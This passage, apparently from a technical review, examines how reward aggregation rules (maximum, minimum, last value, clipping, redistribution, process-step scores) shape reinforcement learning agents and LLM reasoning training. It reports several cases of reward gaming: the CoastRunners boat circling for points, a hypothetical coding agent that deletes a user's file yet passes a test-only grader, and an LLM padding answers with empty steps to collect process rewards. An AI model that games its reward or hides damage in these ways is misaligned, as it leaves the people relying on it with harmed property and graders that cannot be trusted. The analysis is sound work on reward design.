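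Later papers disagree about who made the mistake. Veviurko and colleagues write that Gottipati and colleagues corrected Quah and Quek, who had swapped the average and the maximum, though the corrected rule still failed when chance was involved. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) write in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* that Gottipati and colleagues rediscovered Quah and Quek's algorithm. The 2020 paper by Gottipati and colleagues contains two versions of the rule. Its main equation averages after taking the maximum, but the update in its convergence proof averages over the future before taking the maximum. If chance determines only the next state, and that state's reward is certain, the main equation gives the correct 1.5 and the other version gives 1. If the draw comes one step later, both give 1.

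The other convenient property of addition, that past rewards don't affect the best choice, fails too. In the example from Veviurko and colleagues, an agent that starts at the second step should choose 9 or 7, which averages 8, over 12 or 0, which averages 6. An agent that has already received a 6 should choose 12 or 0, because its highest reward will then be 12 or 6, which averages 9. If it can't remember the 6, it will plan at the start to choose 12 or 0 and switch to 9 or 7 one step later, much like the people with non-geometric discounting whom Strotz described.

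### Carrying the running maximum

The repair is to make the largest reward so far, m, part of the state. Nägele and colleagues then pay the agent only for improvements on it. The first reward counts in full, and every later reward r becomes

max(0, r − m)

These payments add up to the episode's maximum, so an ordinary algorithm can maximise their sum. The same method works for other rules. At each step, the agent receives the change in the return so far. For an episode with rewards 3, 1, 5 and 4, the payments are:

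| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Maximum | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Minimum | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last value | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Mean | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.25 |

Nägele and colleagues proved that the expected total of these new rewards equals the expected return under the chosen rule, for every policy and whether or not outcomes involve chance. In the earlier example, the agent receives 1 and then either 0 or 1 more, so the expected total is 1.5, which is correct.

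They illustrate the need for the extra information with a two-step task scored by its minimum reward. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal odds. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a 1 it should gamble, because taking the 0 would certainly lower the minimum and the gamble probably wouldn't. After a −1 it should take the 0, because the gamble can only lower the minimum further. This policy averages −0.15. A method that Cui and Yu published in 2023 does not track the earlier reward, so it always takes the 0 and averages −0.5.

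The construction is closely related to potential-based shaping. Suppose the agent receives the whole return as a single reward at the end, and the designer adds shaping rewards with γ = 1, using the return so far as the potential. The combined rewards then equal those in the table.

It also extends some earlier results to these rules. With the enlarged states, the rewards before an action are already fixed when the agent chooses it, so an algorithm can again leave them out of that action's credit. The maximum is now a weighted sum of visits to the enlarged states, so Skalse and colleagues' argument applies again if the task has finitely many such states and the policies can vary freely in each of them. Under those conditions, the maximum is a hackable proxy for the total, apart from the exceptions in their theorem.

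The rewards above add up to the intended objective only if γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the maximum row would add up to 3 + 0.81 × 2 = 4.62 instead of 5. Veviurko and colleagues handle discounting by dividing the running maximum by γ at each step, so that it stays comparable with new rewards. If the agent received a reward of 5 at the start and γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later has to exceed 5/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 14.3 to replace it as the maximum. They proved that learning with the running maximum as an extra variable converges to the correct values even when outcomes are random. On simulated goal-reaching tasks, they report better results from maximizing the largest reward than from maximizing the sum.

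One drawback of the maximum objective is that the agent receives no reward on most steps. In optimisation problems with many hundreds of steps per episode, Nägele and colleagues found that learning was slow at first, perhaps because an untrained agent mostly makes its solution worse and so gets no reward for almost the whole episode. They suggest starting with short episodes and lengthening them during training.

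### Which rules decompose

A rule is much more practical if the agent can summarise past rewards in a few numbers instead of carrying the full list, which grows with every step. Tang and colleagues gave a general account of such rules in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*. Each rule needs a starting summary, a formula that updates the summary with each new reward, and a formula that turns the final summary into a return. For the mean, the summary is a count and a total. Starting from (0, 0), the rewards 2, 6 and 4 give (1, 2), (2, 8) and (3, 12), so the return is 12/3 = 4.

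| Rule | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| Sum, maximum or minimum | One running value |
| Range | The largest and smallest rewards |
| Mean | The count and the total |
| Variance | The count, the total and the total of the squares |
| k-th largest reward | The k largest rewards |
| Median | No summary of fixed size is enough |

The median fails because a reward that doesn't affect it now can affect it later. The lists 1, 2, 9 and 0, 2, 3 both have a median of 2. If two rewards of 10 are added to each list, the medians become 9 and 3, so an agent that had stored only the 2 could not calculate the new median.

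Tang and colleagues use the summary differently from Nägele and colleagues. Instead of adding a summary of the past to the state, they have the agent predict a summary of the future. This leads to a Bellman equation for each rule in the table except the median:

summary(s) = update(r, summary(s′))

Keeping the state and the rewards unchanged avoids the larger state space. In a deterministic task, this works well for the maximum and minimum, because a higher return from later steps can never lower the overall return.

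The mean is harder to handle, even in a deterministic task. Suppose the agent has earned 0 on its first step and can now take either one step worth 3 or four steps worth 2 each. The first option has the higher mean over the remaining steps (3 against 2), but the second has the higher mean over the whole episode (1.6 against 1.5). Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, and no such policy exists in this task. Their equation for optimal behaviour holds when such a policy exists, but it doesn't guarantee that one does.

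Tang and colleagues note that their approach can pursue two different objectives when outcomes are random. The first is the expected maximum reward, which was 1.5 in the earlier example, and the second is the maximum of the expected rewards, which was 1. They say that their version of PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, optimises the second, but they argue that both are useful. The first suits a chemist who can look back and keep the best molecule, while the second suits someone who must choose in advance which step will count. To learn the first, they suggest predicting the whole distribution of returns, which they leave to later work.

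### What the maximum leaves unrewarded

When an agent is scored on its largest reward and the largest so far is m, a step with an uncertain reward X raises that maximum by E[max(0, X − m)] on average. Any reward at or below m adds nothing, however low it is. Once the agent has received the highest reward it can get, every later action has the same value, so training doesn't favor careful actions over careless ones. Damage before the peak doesn't lower the score either, unless it makes the peak harder to reach.

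Under the same formula, success makes an agent more willing to gamble. With m = 0, the policy that earns 9 or 7 is worth 8, and the one that earns 12 or 0 is worth 6. With m = 6, they are worth 2 and 3. With m = 10, they are worth 0 and 1.

A grid task in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* shows this indifference. Each move gives a reward between −10 and −1, and reaching the goal gives 10. When the objective was the undiscounted maximum reward, the agent learned a value of 10 for every action in every square. It could still reach the goal after any action, so it had no reason to prefer one action over another or to hurry. With γ = 0.9, it took the shortest route but still ignored the penalties along the way.

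Tang and colleagues also trained a simulated lunar lander, a one-legged hopping robot and a four-legged walking robot under five rules, with four random seeds for each. With a discounted maximum, the lander used its engines aggressively and tended to land hard or lose control. The hopping robot lunged for one high reward and lost its balance, and the walking robot ran too fast and rolled over. In each case, a single high reward counted for more than staying upright. Adding the maximum to the discounted sum removed most of the problem for the lander, which behaved much as it did under the sum alone, but the walking robot remained unstable. The evidence on behaviour is mainly sample runs and the paper's descriptions of them, so it doesn't establish how often these failures occur.

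It is sometimes useful for an objective to ignore how the agent reached its peak and what it does afterwards. For example, simplifying a circuit may require a few steps that first make it more complicated. If the agent can keep the best version it has found, the objective shouldn't penalise those steps. For problems like this, Nägele and colleagues maximise the best cumulative improvement reached at any point. The agent doesn't have to learn when to stop, and it loses nothing by leaving a good solution to look for a better one.

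The danger from overrated steps grows quickly with episode length. If a scorer wrongly gives top marks to 1% of steps, independently, a 100-step episode has a 63% chance of containing at least one such error.

### What the minimum leaves unrewarded

When the objective is the minimum reward, a later step with reward X changes the expected score by E[min(0, X − m)], where m is now the lowest reward so far. This is never positive, so an agent that can end the episode early may gain by doing so. Suppose a job takes five steps, with rewards 8, 7, 3, 7 and 9. An agent that finishes the job scores 3, while one that quits after the first step scores 8. To prevent this, the designer can fix the episode's length or give unfinished work a low reward.

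The minimum penalises only the worst event. This seems attractive for safety because good steps cannot make up for a dangerous one, but it also gives the agent less reason for caution after something has gone wrong, when it needs that reason most. If a self-driving car has already had a collision worth −10, a second collision worth −10 does not lower its score, whereas a sum would count both.

An unavoidable bad step has a similar effect. If the task begins with a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, the return can't exceed 1, and the agent gains nothing by earning 5 instead of 2 later. This may explain why the hopping robot in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* learned to stand still under the minimum. Part of its reward is for forward speed, but it has almost no speed at the start, and moving faster later could not raise the reward for that first moment. Tang and colleagues' own explanation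 is that it stood still to avoid negative rewards.

The walking robot also became passive, stayed close to the ground and eventually collapsed, which ended the episode early. The lander descended cautiously, which Tang and colleagues count as a success for the minimum in risk-averse tasks. But in the sample run they show, it had not finished when the episode was cut off after 33 seconds, while the lander trained on the sum finished in 10 seconds.

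Discounting can also make the minimum fall as an episode gets longer, even when nothing has gone wrong. If every reward is 2 and γ is 0.9, the tenth reward counts as only 0.77. A penalty of 10 on the tenth step would count as only 3.9, which gives the agent a reason to delay accidents instead of preventing them.

Language-model developers have scored a chain of reasoning by its lowest-scoring step. In this setting, the last step is usually the answer, and the model is less able to quit early.

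### What the last value leaves unrewarded

If only the last reward counts, earlier events matter only through their effect on the final state. With rewards of 2, −8 and 4, the changes, starting from 0, are +2, −10 and +12. They sum to 4, the last reward, so the damage at the second step cancels out. A cleaning robot could break a vase, sweep the pieces under a rug and receive the full reward for a tidy room. Damage that remains visible still lowers the return, so the robot has an incentive to repair damage or hide it, whichever is easier.

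If the agent can choose when the episode ends and the task is deterministic, it can stop at its highest reward, so the best possible return is the same whether the objective uses the last reward or the maximum. If the episode length is fixed, the agent has to reach a high reward and hold it until the end, or reach it on the final step. A robot can then score well after lying on the floor until the last moment, but it scores badly if it stands upright for 99 steps and falls on the last one.

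### Paying late and scoring only the end

Rewards can look final-weighted either because the designer gives the sum of every step's reward at the end or because only the last step's reward counts. Suppose plan A earns 5, 5 and 1, and plan B earns 0, 0 and 3. Giving the sum at the end yields 11 for A and 3 for B, the same as their ordinary sums, so A is still preferred. Counting only the last step yields 1 for A and 3 for B, so B is preferred.

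With γ = 1, giving the total reward at the end of an episode leaves every episode's return unchanged, so the value of every policy and the best policy stay the same. With a lower γ this is no longer true, because discounting shrinks the final reward more in longer episodes, as it does with an outcome reward. The final reward also depends on the whole history, so a learner that predicts values from the state needs the running total included in that state.

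Giving all the reward at the end of an episode makes learning harder, because it hides which action earned what. Suppose each of 100 steps earns 0 or 1 at random, and the right action on the last step earns 1 more. If the agent receives each reward as it occurs, the algorithm can evaluate the last action from the last reward alone. If the agent receives only the total, the algorithm has to detect a difference of 1 among totals with a standard deviation of 5. Without a good baseline, learning from the total takes roughly a hundred times as many episodes.

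A language model trained on outcome rewards may be optimizing only the end result or a total over the whole session, depending on what the grader examines. Suppose a coding agent deletes a user's file, then fixes the bug it was asked to fix. If the grader only runs the tests, the agent gets full marks despite the deletion. A grader that reads the whole session and subtracts points for the deletion is scoring the total, but giving it at the end. In both cases the rewards in the training data are a row of zeros followed by one number, so the developer has to look at the grader to know which objective the model is learning.

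## Experiments in simulated games and robots

In a simulated game or robot task, researchers know the true score, so they can check whether changing the reward weighting helps an agent do what they wanted. Most of the experiments below date from before 2025 and used networks far smaller than today's language models, so they are better evidence of how a weighting can go wrong than of how current systems behave.

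### Clipping large rewards

DQN, a program that DeepMind developed between 2013 and 2015, learned Q-values with a neural network and played many Atari games with the same training settings. A point in Pong is worth 1, but eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger updates, so a step size that suits one game can ruin learning in another. DeepMind therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Atari scores are whole numbers, so each reward became −1, 0 or 1.

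Clipping shrinks large rewards more than small ones, unlike multiplying every reward by the same number. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores instead of how much. They give the value of a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man as 25 points, so 64 pellets equal one 1,600-point ghost, but after clipping, two pellets are worth more than the ghost.

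Their alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the values the network has to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of those values, and the network learns to predict (value − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same on the original scale. Suppose the network outputs 5 when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and a large reward then moves μ to 2 and σ to 10. Pop-Art changes the last layer so that it outputs 0.3, and the prediction is still 2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5. Without the adjustment, the prediction would jump to 2 + 10 × 5 = 52, and the predictions for every other situation would shift too.

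Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the methods on 57 games. With neither clipping nor Pop-Art, the typical size of the gradient varied between games by a factor of more than a million, which explains why no single step size worked. Clipping reduced the factor to almost 10,000, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than 100. (These ranges cover 95% of the games.)

Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was +0.4%, but the mean was +34%, because scores rose dramatically in some games and fell sharply in others. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it went for a valuable mothership, which took it to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and ended up with more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards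 more than a dozen or so seconds away, so even the agent trained on unclipped rewards was not optimizing the full game score. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise treats clipping and discounting as two separate ways designers replace the score they care about with one that is easier to learn.

Clipping rewards proved hard to beat on Atari. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports on a single agent trained to play all 57 games. With Pop-Art, its median score was 110% of the human level with clipping and 101% without. Without Pop-Art, it scored about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without. In *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the other methods tested. The paper's explanation is that in many Atari games, collecting lots of rewards of any size happens to be good play. This may not be true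 of other tasks.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant can also prevent learning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests this on Catch, a very simple game, using a policy-gradient algorithm with a critic and 12 random seeds. The algorithm scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards and 0.002 with rewards a thousand times larger. Adding Pop-Art raised the second score to 0.996. With rewards a thousand times smaller, the algorithm stayed close to random play with or without Pop-Art.

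### The boat that circled

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, first described an agent that learned to score highly in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without finishing the race. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly by making progress, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

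The boat could keep scoring by circling the lagoon because the targets reappeared. Suppose, for illustration, that the full course has 40 targets worth 1 point each and a lap of the lagoon earns 3 points. After 14 laps the circling boat has 42 points, more than the full course offers, and each further lap adds 3. A bonus for finishing would help only if it exceeded everything the boat could earn by circling in the time available, and reward clipping could reduce that bonus to the value of a single target.

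Scoring the boat by its largest single reward would remove its incentive to circle. But if all the targets were worth the same, it would also remove the incentive to keep racing after hitting the first one. Rewarding each target only once would fix this particular loop without removing the incentive to race.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as shaping rewards that changed the best policy because they were not potential-based. This description treats finishing the race as the original objective, but in OpenAI's account the points were the game's own score, and circling scored very well. The case comes from a single game and does not provide an estimate of how often training produces such loops.

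### Maximising the peak in two robot tasks

A robot learning to reach a goal can have a similar problem if it receives small rewards on the way, because it can collect one of them repeatedly instead of continuing to the goal. Maximising the largest reward removes that incentive, and Veviurko and colleagues tested whether it also makes it easier for the robot to learn to reach the goal.

The first experiment used a chain of five states. The agent earns a reward of 1 for entering or staying in the last state, and less for a middle state. During training, the researchers randomly skipped some of the updates for the last state, to imitate tasks in which the agent rarely reaches its goal. The more updates they skipped, the greater the advantage of maximizing the largest reward over maximizing the sum of rewards.

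For example, suppose γ is 0.99, and each step earns 0.5 in the middle state and 1 at the goal. Under the sum, staying in the middle state is worth 50 and staying at the goal is worth 100, but both estimates start at 0 and grow with each update. After 100 updates for the middle state and 10 for the goal, the estimates are about 31.7 and 9.6, so the worse state looks better. Under the maximum, one update each gives the correct values, 0.5 and 1.

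The first robot task was a maze in which the agent steers a ball by accelerating it. Veviurko and colleagues trained standard and maximum versions of PPO and of TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that learns Q-values. They tried six reward functions on two mazes, one with a single goal position and one with two. One function rewarded only the goal, and another used straight-line distance. The other four used the length of the route through the maze and gave this distance reward in every cell, every second cell, every third or every fourth. The maximum versions worked with all four spacings, but the standard versions failed when the rewards were far apart and tended to settle in a cell with an intermediate reward.

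Another test replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. The version of TD3 that tracks the running maximum still solved the maze, but the simpler rule from Gottipati and colleagues gave highly inconsistent results, as the theory predicts when chance is involved.

In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to push or slide a puck to a target. The reward at each step was minus the puck's distance from the target. The maximum version of TD3 learned both pushing and sliding, and the standard version learned neither. The comparison is weak because earlier work had found that standard methods need special techniques to solve these tasks, and Veviurko and colleagues did not compare their method with those techniques.

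The results also depend on the measure of success, which counted an episode as successful if the agent reached the goal at any point. This measure is itself a kind of maximum, so a ball that rolled through the goal and crashed into a wall would still count as a success. The experiments therefore support using the peak reward to find a goal, but they don't test whether the agent behaves well after reaching it.

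The standard and maximum versions differed in more than their objectives. In the maze, standard PPO used a γ of 0.99 and the maximum version used 0.999, which raises the weight of a reward 500 steps ahead from 0.7% to 61%. The maximum version also collected twice as many steps between updates. For TD3, the discount factors were 0.99 and 0.995. However, Veviurko and colleagues tuned the route-based reward on the standard algorithms, which should have favoured those algorithms. A run with matching discount factors would show how much of the gain came from the maximum.

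### Moving a final reward back to the steps that earned it

Another way to help an agent that rarely sees a reward is to change when the reward arrives but keep the total the same. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) starts with tasks that give the whole reward at the end and moves it back to the steps that seem to have earned it. It trains an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, to predict the episode's return after every step. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction.

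Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 10, and the predicted return starts at 0 and is 2, 2, 9 and 9 after the four steps. Each step receives the change in the prediction, so the steps receive 2, 0, 7 and 0. A final correction of 1 makes up the difference between the last prediction and the actual return.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
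| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After redistribution | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

With γ = 1, moving the reward leaves the best policy unchanged even if the predictions are poor, but good predictions make learning easier. In the ideal case, the expected reward after the current step is always zero, so the agent can judge an action by the reward that immediately follows it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping does not achieve this because it leaves the original reward at the end.

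A poor predictor can still mislead the agent during training. Some versions of the method evaluate an action only by its immediate redistributed reward, which is correct only if the redistribution is close to ideal. If the LSTM assigns reward to a useless step, the correction at the end keeps the total right, but these versions don't include that correction when they evaluate the step.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one task, an episode has 20 moves, but only the first two affect the reward. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, for a total of 100, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned faster than every method they compared it with, including potential-based shaping, and its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the length of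 the delay.

The gains on Atari were smaller. PPO with RUDDER had a higher final score than PPO alone on 29 of 52 games and a lower one on 23. If the two were equally likely to score higher on each game, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. The improvement was much larger on Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because their rewards come late. Each score was an average over three seeds. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also had PPO divide rewards by the largest seen so far instead of keeping only their sign. When only the sign is kept, a large delayed reward counts the same as a small immediate one, so the agent has little incentive to wait for it.

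They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly, and that the LSTM needs extra training and struggles with very long sequences. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later methods, including one that trains a model to assign each step a reward so that the rewards add up to the return, and a simpler one that divides the return equally among the steps. In the example above, equal division would give each of the four steps 2.5, which keeps the total but does not identify the useful step.

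### A learning algorithm that overvalues a peak

An agent may misjudge a peak even when its designer has chosen the discounted sum. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) report such a case in algorithms with a setting called λ (lambda), which ranges from 0 to 1. At each step, these algorithms use the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, called the error, to correct their estimates. When λ is 0, each error corrects only the estimate for the state the agent has just left. When λ is higher, the error also corrects the estimates for earlier states, and the correction is multiplied by γλ for each step back.

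The experiment has two paths of ten steps. The steady path earns 2 on every step. The peaked path earns 10 on step 3 and 6 on step 10, and nothing on the other steps. With γ = 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81. Veselý and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units to estimate these values over 1,000 episodes, using plain gradient descent. When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network valued the peaked path more highly than the steady one. The mistake disappeared when they switched to RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient.

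They attribute the mistake to the large reward, which they say causes a "gradient shock" that changes weights shared by all the estimates. But the formula that they trained the network to minimise suggests a simpler explanation:

L = Σ λᵗ (V(sₜ) − [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)])²

This formula weights an error by how late in the episode it occurs, whereas the standard algorithm weights it by its distance from the state it corrects. The two are not equivalent, although Veselý and colleagues treat them as if they were. With λ = 0, this formula trains only the first state, while the standard algorithm still trains every state.

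If the first step is t = 0 and λ is 0.3, the error on step 3 has a weight of 0.09 and the error on step 10 has a weight of about 0.00002. The network therefore learns about the later steps extremely slowly. Considering only the first few rewards is enough to reverse the order of the paths:

| Rewards counted | Steady path | Peaked path |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 3.90 | 0 |
| First 3 | 5.71 | 9.03 |
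| First 4 | 7.42 | 9.03 |
| First 5 | 9.05 | 9.03 |
| All 10 | 16.05 | 12.81 |

The peaked path should look better if learning has reached the third or fourth step but not much further. A very low λ would stop learning before the peak, and a high λ would let it reach the later steps, so the mistake should appear only at values in between.

A calculation without a network produces this pattern. It keeps a separate estimate for each state, starting at 0, and applies the weighted updates 500 times to each path with the paper's step size of 0.01, holding the next state's estimate fixed during each update. With λ = 0.3, the steady path has the higher estimate, about 4.5 to 3.5. With λ = 0.5, the peaked path leads by 7.2 to 6.0, and with λ = 1 the steady path leads again, by about 14 to 11. The range of λ differs from the experiment's, as expected, because a network changes its estimates at a different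 speed. The calculation has no shared weights for a shock to disturb, so the weighting alone can produce the reversal. However, its estimates are too low for both paths, whereas Veselý and colleagues describe an overestimate of the peaked one.

The success of RMSprop is consistent with both explanations. RMSprop reduces unusually large updates, as they point out, but it also enlarges small ones, which could speed up learning about the later steps. Moving the peak to step 8 would be a better test. If large rewards cause shocks, the network should still overvalue the peaked path, but if the weights on late errors are responsible, the network should undervalue that path.

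Veselý and colleagues conclude that adaptive optimisers such as RMSprop are necessary for rational value estimation. They also suggest that similar mathematics may explain the peak-end rule, the human tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. One pair of paths and one tiny network can't support claims this broad, and the paper doesn't report how many random seeds were used. The network only estimated values and never chose a path. The experiment also offers little support for the "end" half of the rule, because even with λ = 0.5 the error on the last step is weighted at only 0.002.

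An adaptive optimiser such as RMSprop is not always enough to deal with rare large targets. In an earlier experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network on small targets with a very large one every thousand samples, and RMSprop performed much like plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent combined with Pop-Art, a different kind of normalisation, did much better.

### Giving later episodes more weight

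Some agents get several episodes in the same unfamiliar environment and can remember the earlier ones. Training an agent to use that memory is called meta-reinforcement learning, and the designer must decide how much each episode counts. If all the returns are added together, later episodes must make up for any reward the agent loses by exploring in an early one. The agent can explore early without lowering its total if only later episodes count.

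*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this by changing RL², which trains a network with memory on the rewards from all episodes. The changed version, E-RL², sets the rewards from designated exploration episodes to zero when it calculates the update. The agent still sees those rewards as it plays, so it can remember where they were.

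Stadie and colleagues used Krazy World, a grid whose rules change from task to task, so that the agent has to discover which squares give rewards, block its way or kill it. E-RL² had the best final score on new grids. RL² did poorly, and its results varied widely between runs. When the researchers examined its behaviour, they found that it repeatedly went to a single goal square and did not explore further. E-RL² also did better than RL² in a set of mazes. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that ignoring early rewards, as E-RL² does, leaves the agent with fewer rewards to learn from.

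Training on the plain sum of rewards can fail even when the policy that maximizes it explores. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) shows this with a row of slot machines and 100 pulls. The first machine always pays 0.5, and the others pay 0 on average, though some pay far more. The best plan is to try the others and then keep using the best one. But an untrained agent doesn't reliably return to a good machine after finding it, so each trial lowers its total reward by 0.5 on average and brings little benefit. Training therefore discourages exploration before the agent has learned to use what it finds. Four of five RL² runs ended up pulling only the first machine, for a total of 50. When that machine paid 0 instead, RL² did well.

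First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. It scores an exploration episode by how well the exploiting policy does next, and ignores the reward earned while exploring. After training, it tries different numbers of exploration episodes and picks the number that gives the highest total reward over all episodes. That total is still the final objective, and only the weights used in training differ.

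Norman and Clune also tested two harder tasks. In the treasure rooms, the agent moves blindly through a grid and collects rewards drawn uniformly from −4 to 2. A new reward averages −1, and returning to it only if it is positive adds an average of 1/3 per later episode, so exploring raises the total reward only if more than three episodes follow. In the mazes, a reward location gives +1 with 30% probability and −1 otherwise. VariBAD and HyperX, like RL², train a single policy on the summed reward.

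| Average total reward | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 127.7 | 56.1 | not included | not included | 5.2 |
| Treasure rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Mazes | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

In the mazes, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin in place, so they received no penalties or rewards. Perfect play would have averaged at most 0.64.

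First-Explore's advantage comes only partly from how it weights the episodes. It also uses a different training method, in which the exploiting policy imitates only episodes that match or beat the best return so far, and it outperformed the other methods even when exploring didn't require sacrificing immediate reward. Still, the other methods improved greatly in the slot-machine and treasure-room tasks when Norman and Clune removed the need for that sacrifice, which supports their explanation of why those methods had failed. Comparing RL² with E-RL² comes closer to testing the effect of the weights alone.

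Ignoring early rewards also means ignoring early penalties. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries a new recipe and damages the kitchen or endangers people, despite negative rewards for doing so. They suggest adding a safety penalty when training the exploring policy, so that the robot is willing to risk making a bad meal but not starting a fire.

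## Language-model experiments on combining the scores of reasoning steps

In a simulated game, the program supplies the reward for each step, but when a language model answers a maths problem, the reward usually comes from a process reward model. This model reads the problem and the answer up to the end of a step, then scores that step. The training software splits the answer into steps at a fixed mark, such as a blank line, and attaches each score to the last token of its step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) writes the usual training objective as the plain sum of these scores.

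The scores depend on the labels used to train the process reward model. People can provide these labels by marking each step of many solutions as correct or incorrect. Alternatively, a language model can try to finish the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step is labeled correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

Neither label measures whether a step was needed. A step that restates the question is correct and leaves the solution as likely to succeed as before, so both methods should give it a high score. If each such step scores 0.9, twenty of them add 18 to the sum. A positive score for harmless steps therefore acts like the per-step bonus that made stalling the best policy in the earlier example. Easy steps also have an advantage, because a step that announces a plan is less likely to contain an error than one that carries it out.

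### Paying for empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in training in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Alibaba's small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned a score of at most 1 from a process reward model.

The answers grew much longer, with many more steps. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its answer began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps consisted of one word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still raised the return because its score was positive. The whole answer earned 146.42, almost thirty times the reward for a correct answer.

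Gao and colleagues also padded a correct solution by hand to see which scoring rules would give the padded version a higher score. The sum scored it higher, even with a fixed penalty per step, and so did the mean when they repeated the last sentence enough times. For example, if two steps score 0.8 and the last one scores 0.99, the mean is 0.86, but with ten copies of the last step it is 0.96.

### Clip and Delta

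Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the rewards. Write pₖ for the score of step k, in an answer with K steps. The first change, Clip, uses a threshold η (eta):

rₖ = min(pₖ − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and one that scores 0.20 earns −0.70. Clip treats all good steps as equal, as the minimum does, but it still counts every bad one. No step can earn a positive reward, so the sum cannot rise above zero, and adding steps can only lower it or leave it unchanged. In principle this encourages short answers, and the separate reward for a correct answer has to counter that.

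The second change, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

rₖ = pₖ − pₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, with rₖ = pₖ for k = K − 1 and rₖ = 0 for k = K

The last step gets no process reward because the check on the final answer already covers it. If the scores are 0.98, 0.97, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.90, the rewards are 0.01, 0.77, 0.08, 0.12 and 0. Adding the rewards from any of the first four steps onwards gives that step's score, such as 0.98 from the first step, 0.97 from the second and 0.20 from the third. The return from process rewards therefore never exceeds 1.

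Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, but it can change the best policy because the extra reward still to come depends on the score of the step the model is about to write.

Delta also breaks the algorithm's assumption that past rewards are fixed when the policy chooses an action. A high score for step 3 raises the return from step 3 but lowers the reward recorded at step 2 by the same amount. The algorithm counts only the first effect, so in practice Delta credits each step with its own score. If the algorithm counted both effects, they would cancel, and only the first step would receive any credit from its process score. Delta stops a long answer from accumulating reward, but it doesn't stop the model from learning to favor easy steps over hard ones.

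The table gives the accuracy of the 1.5B model on MATH, a test of competition problems, when it always chose the most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer + raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% |
| Correct answer + normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% |
| Correct answer + normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% |
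| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Training on raw step scores made the model far worse. Clip and Delta prevented this, but added little to what the correct-answer reward achieved alone. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, adding step scores adjusted with Clip and Delta to that reward changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points. The gains were larger, about 1 to 2 points on most models, when the models sampled their tokens at random.

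### Replacing the sum with the minimum

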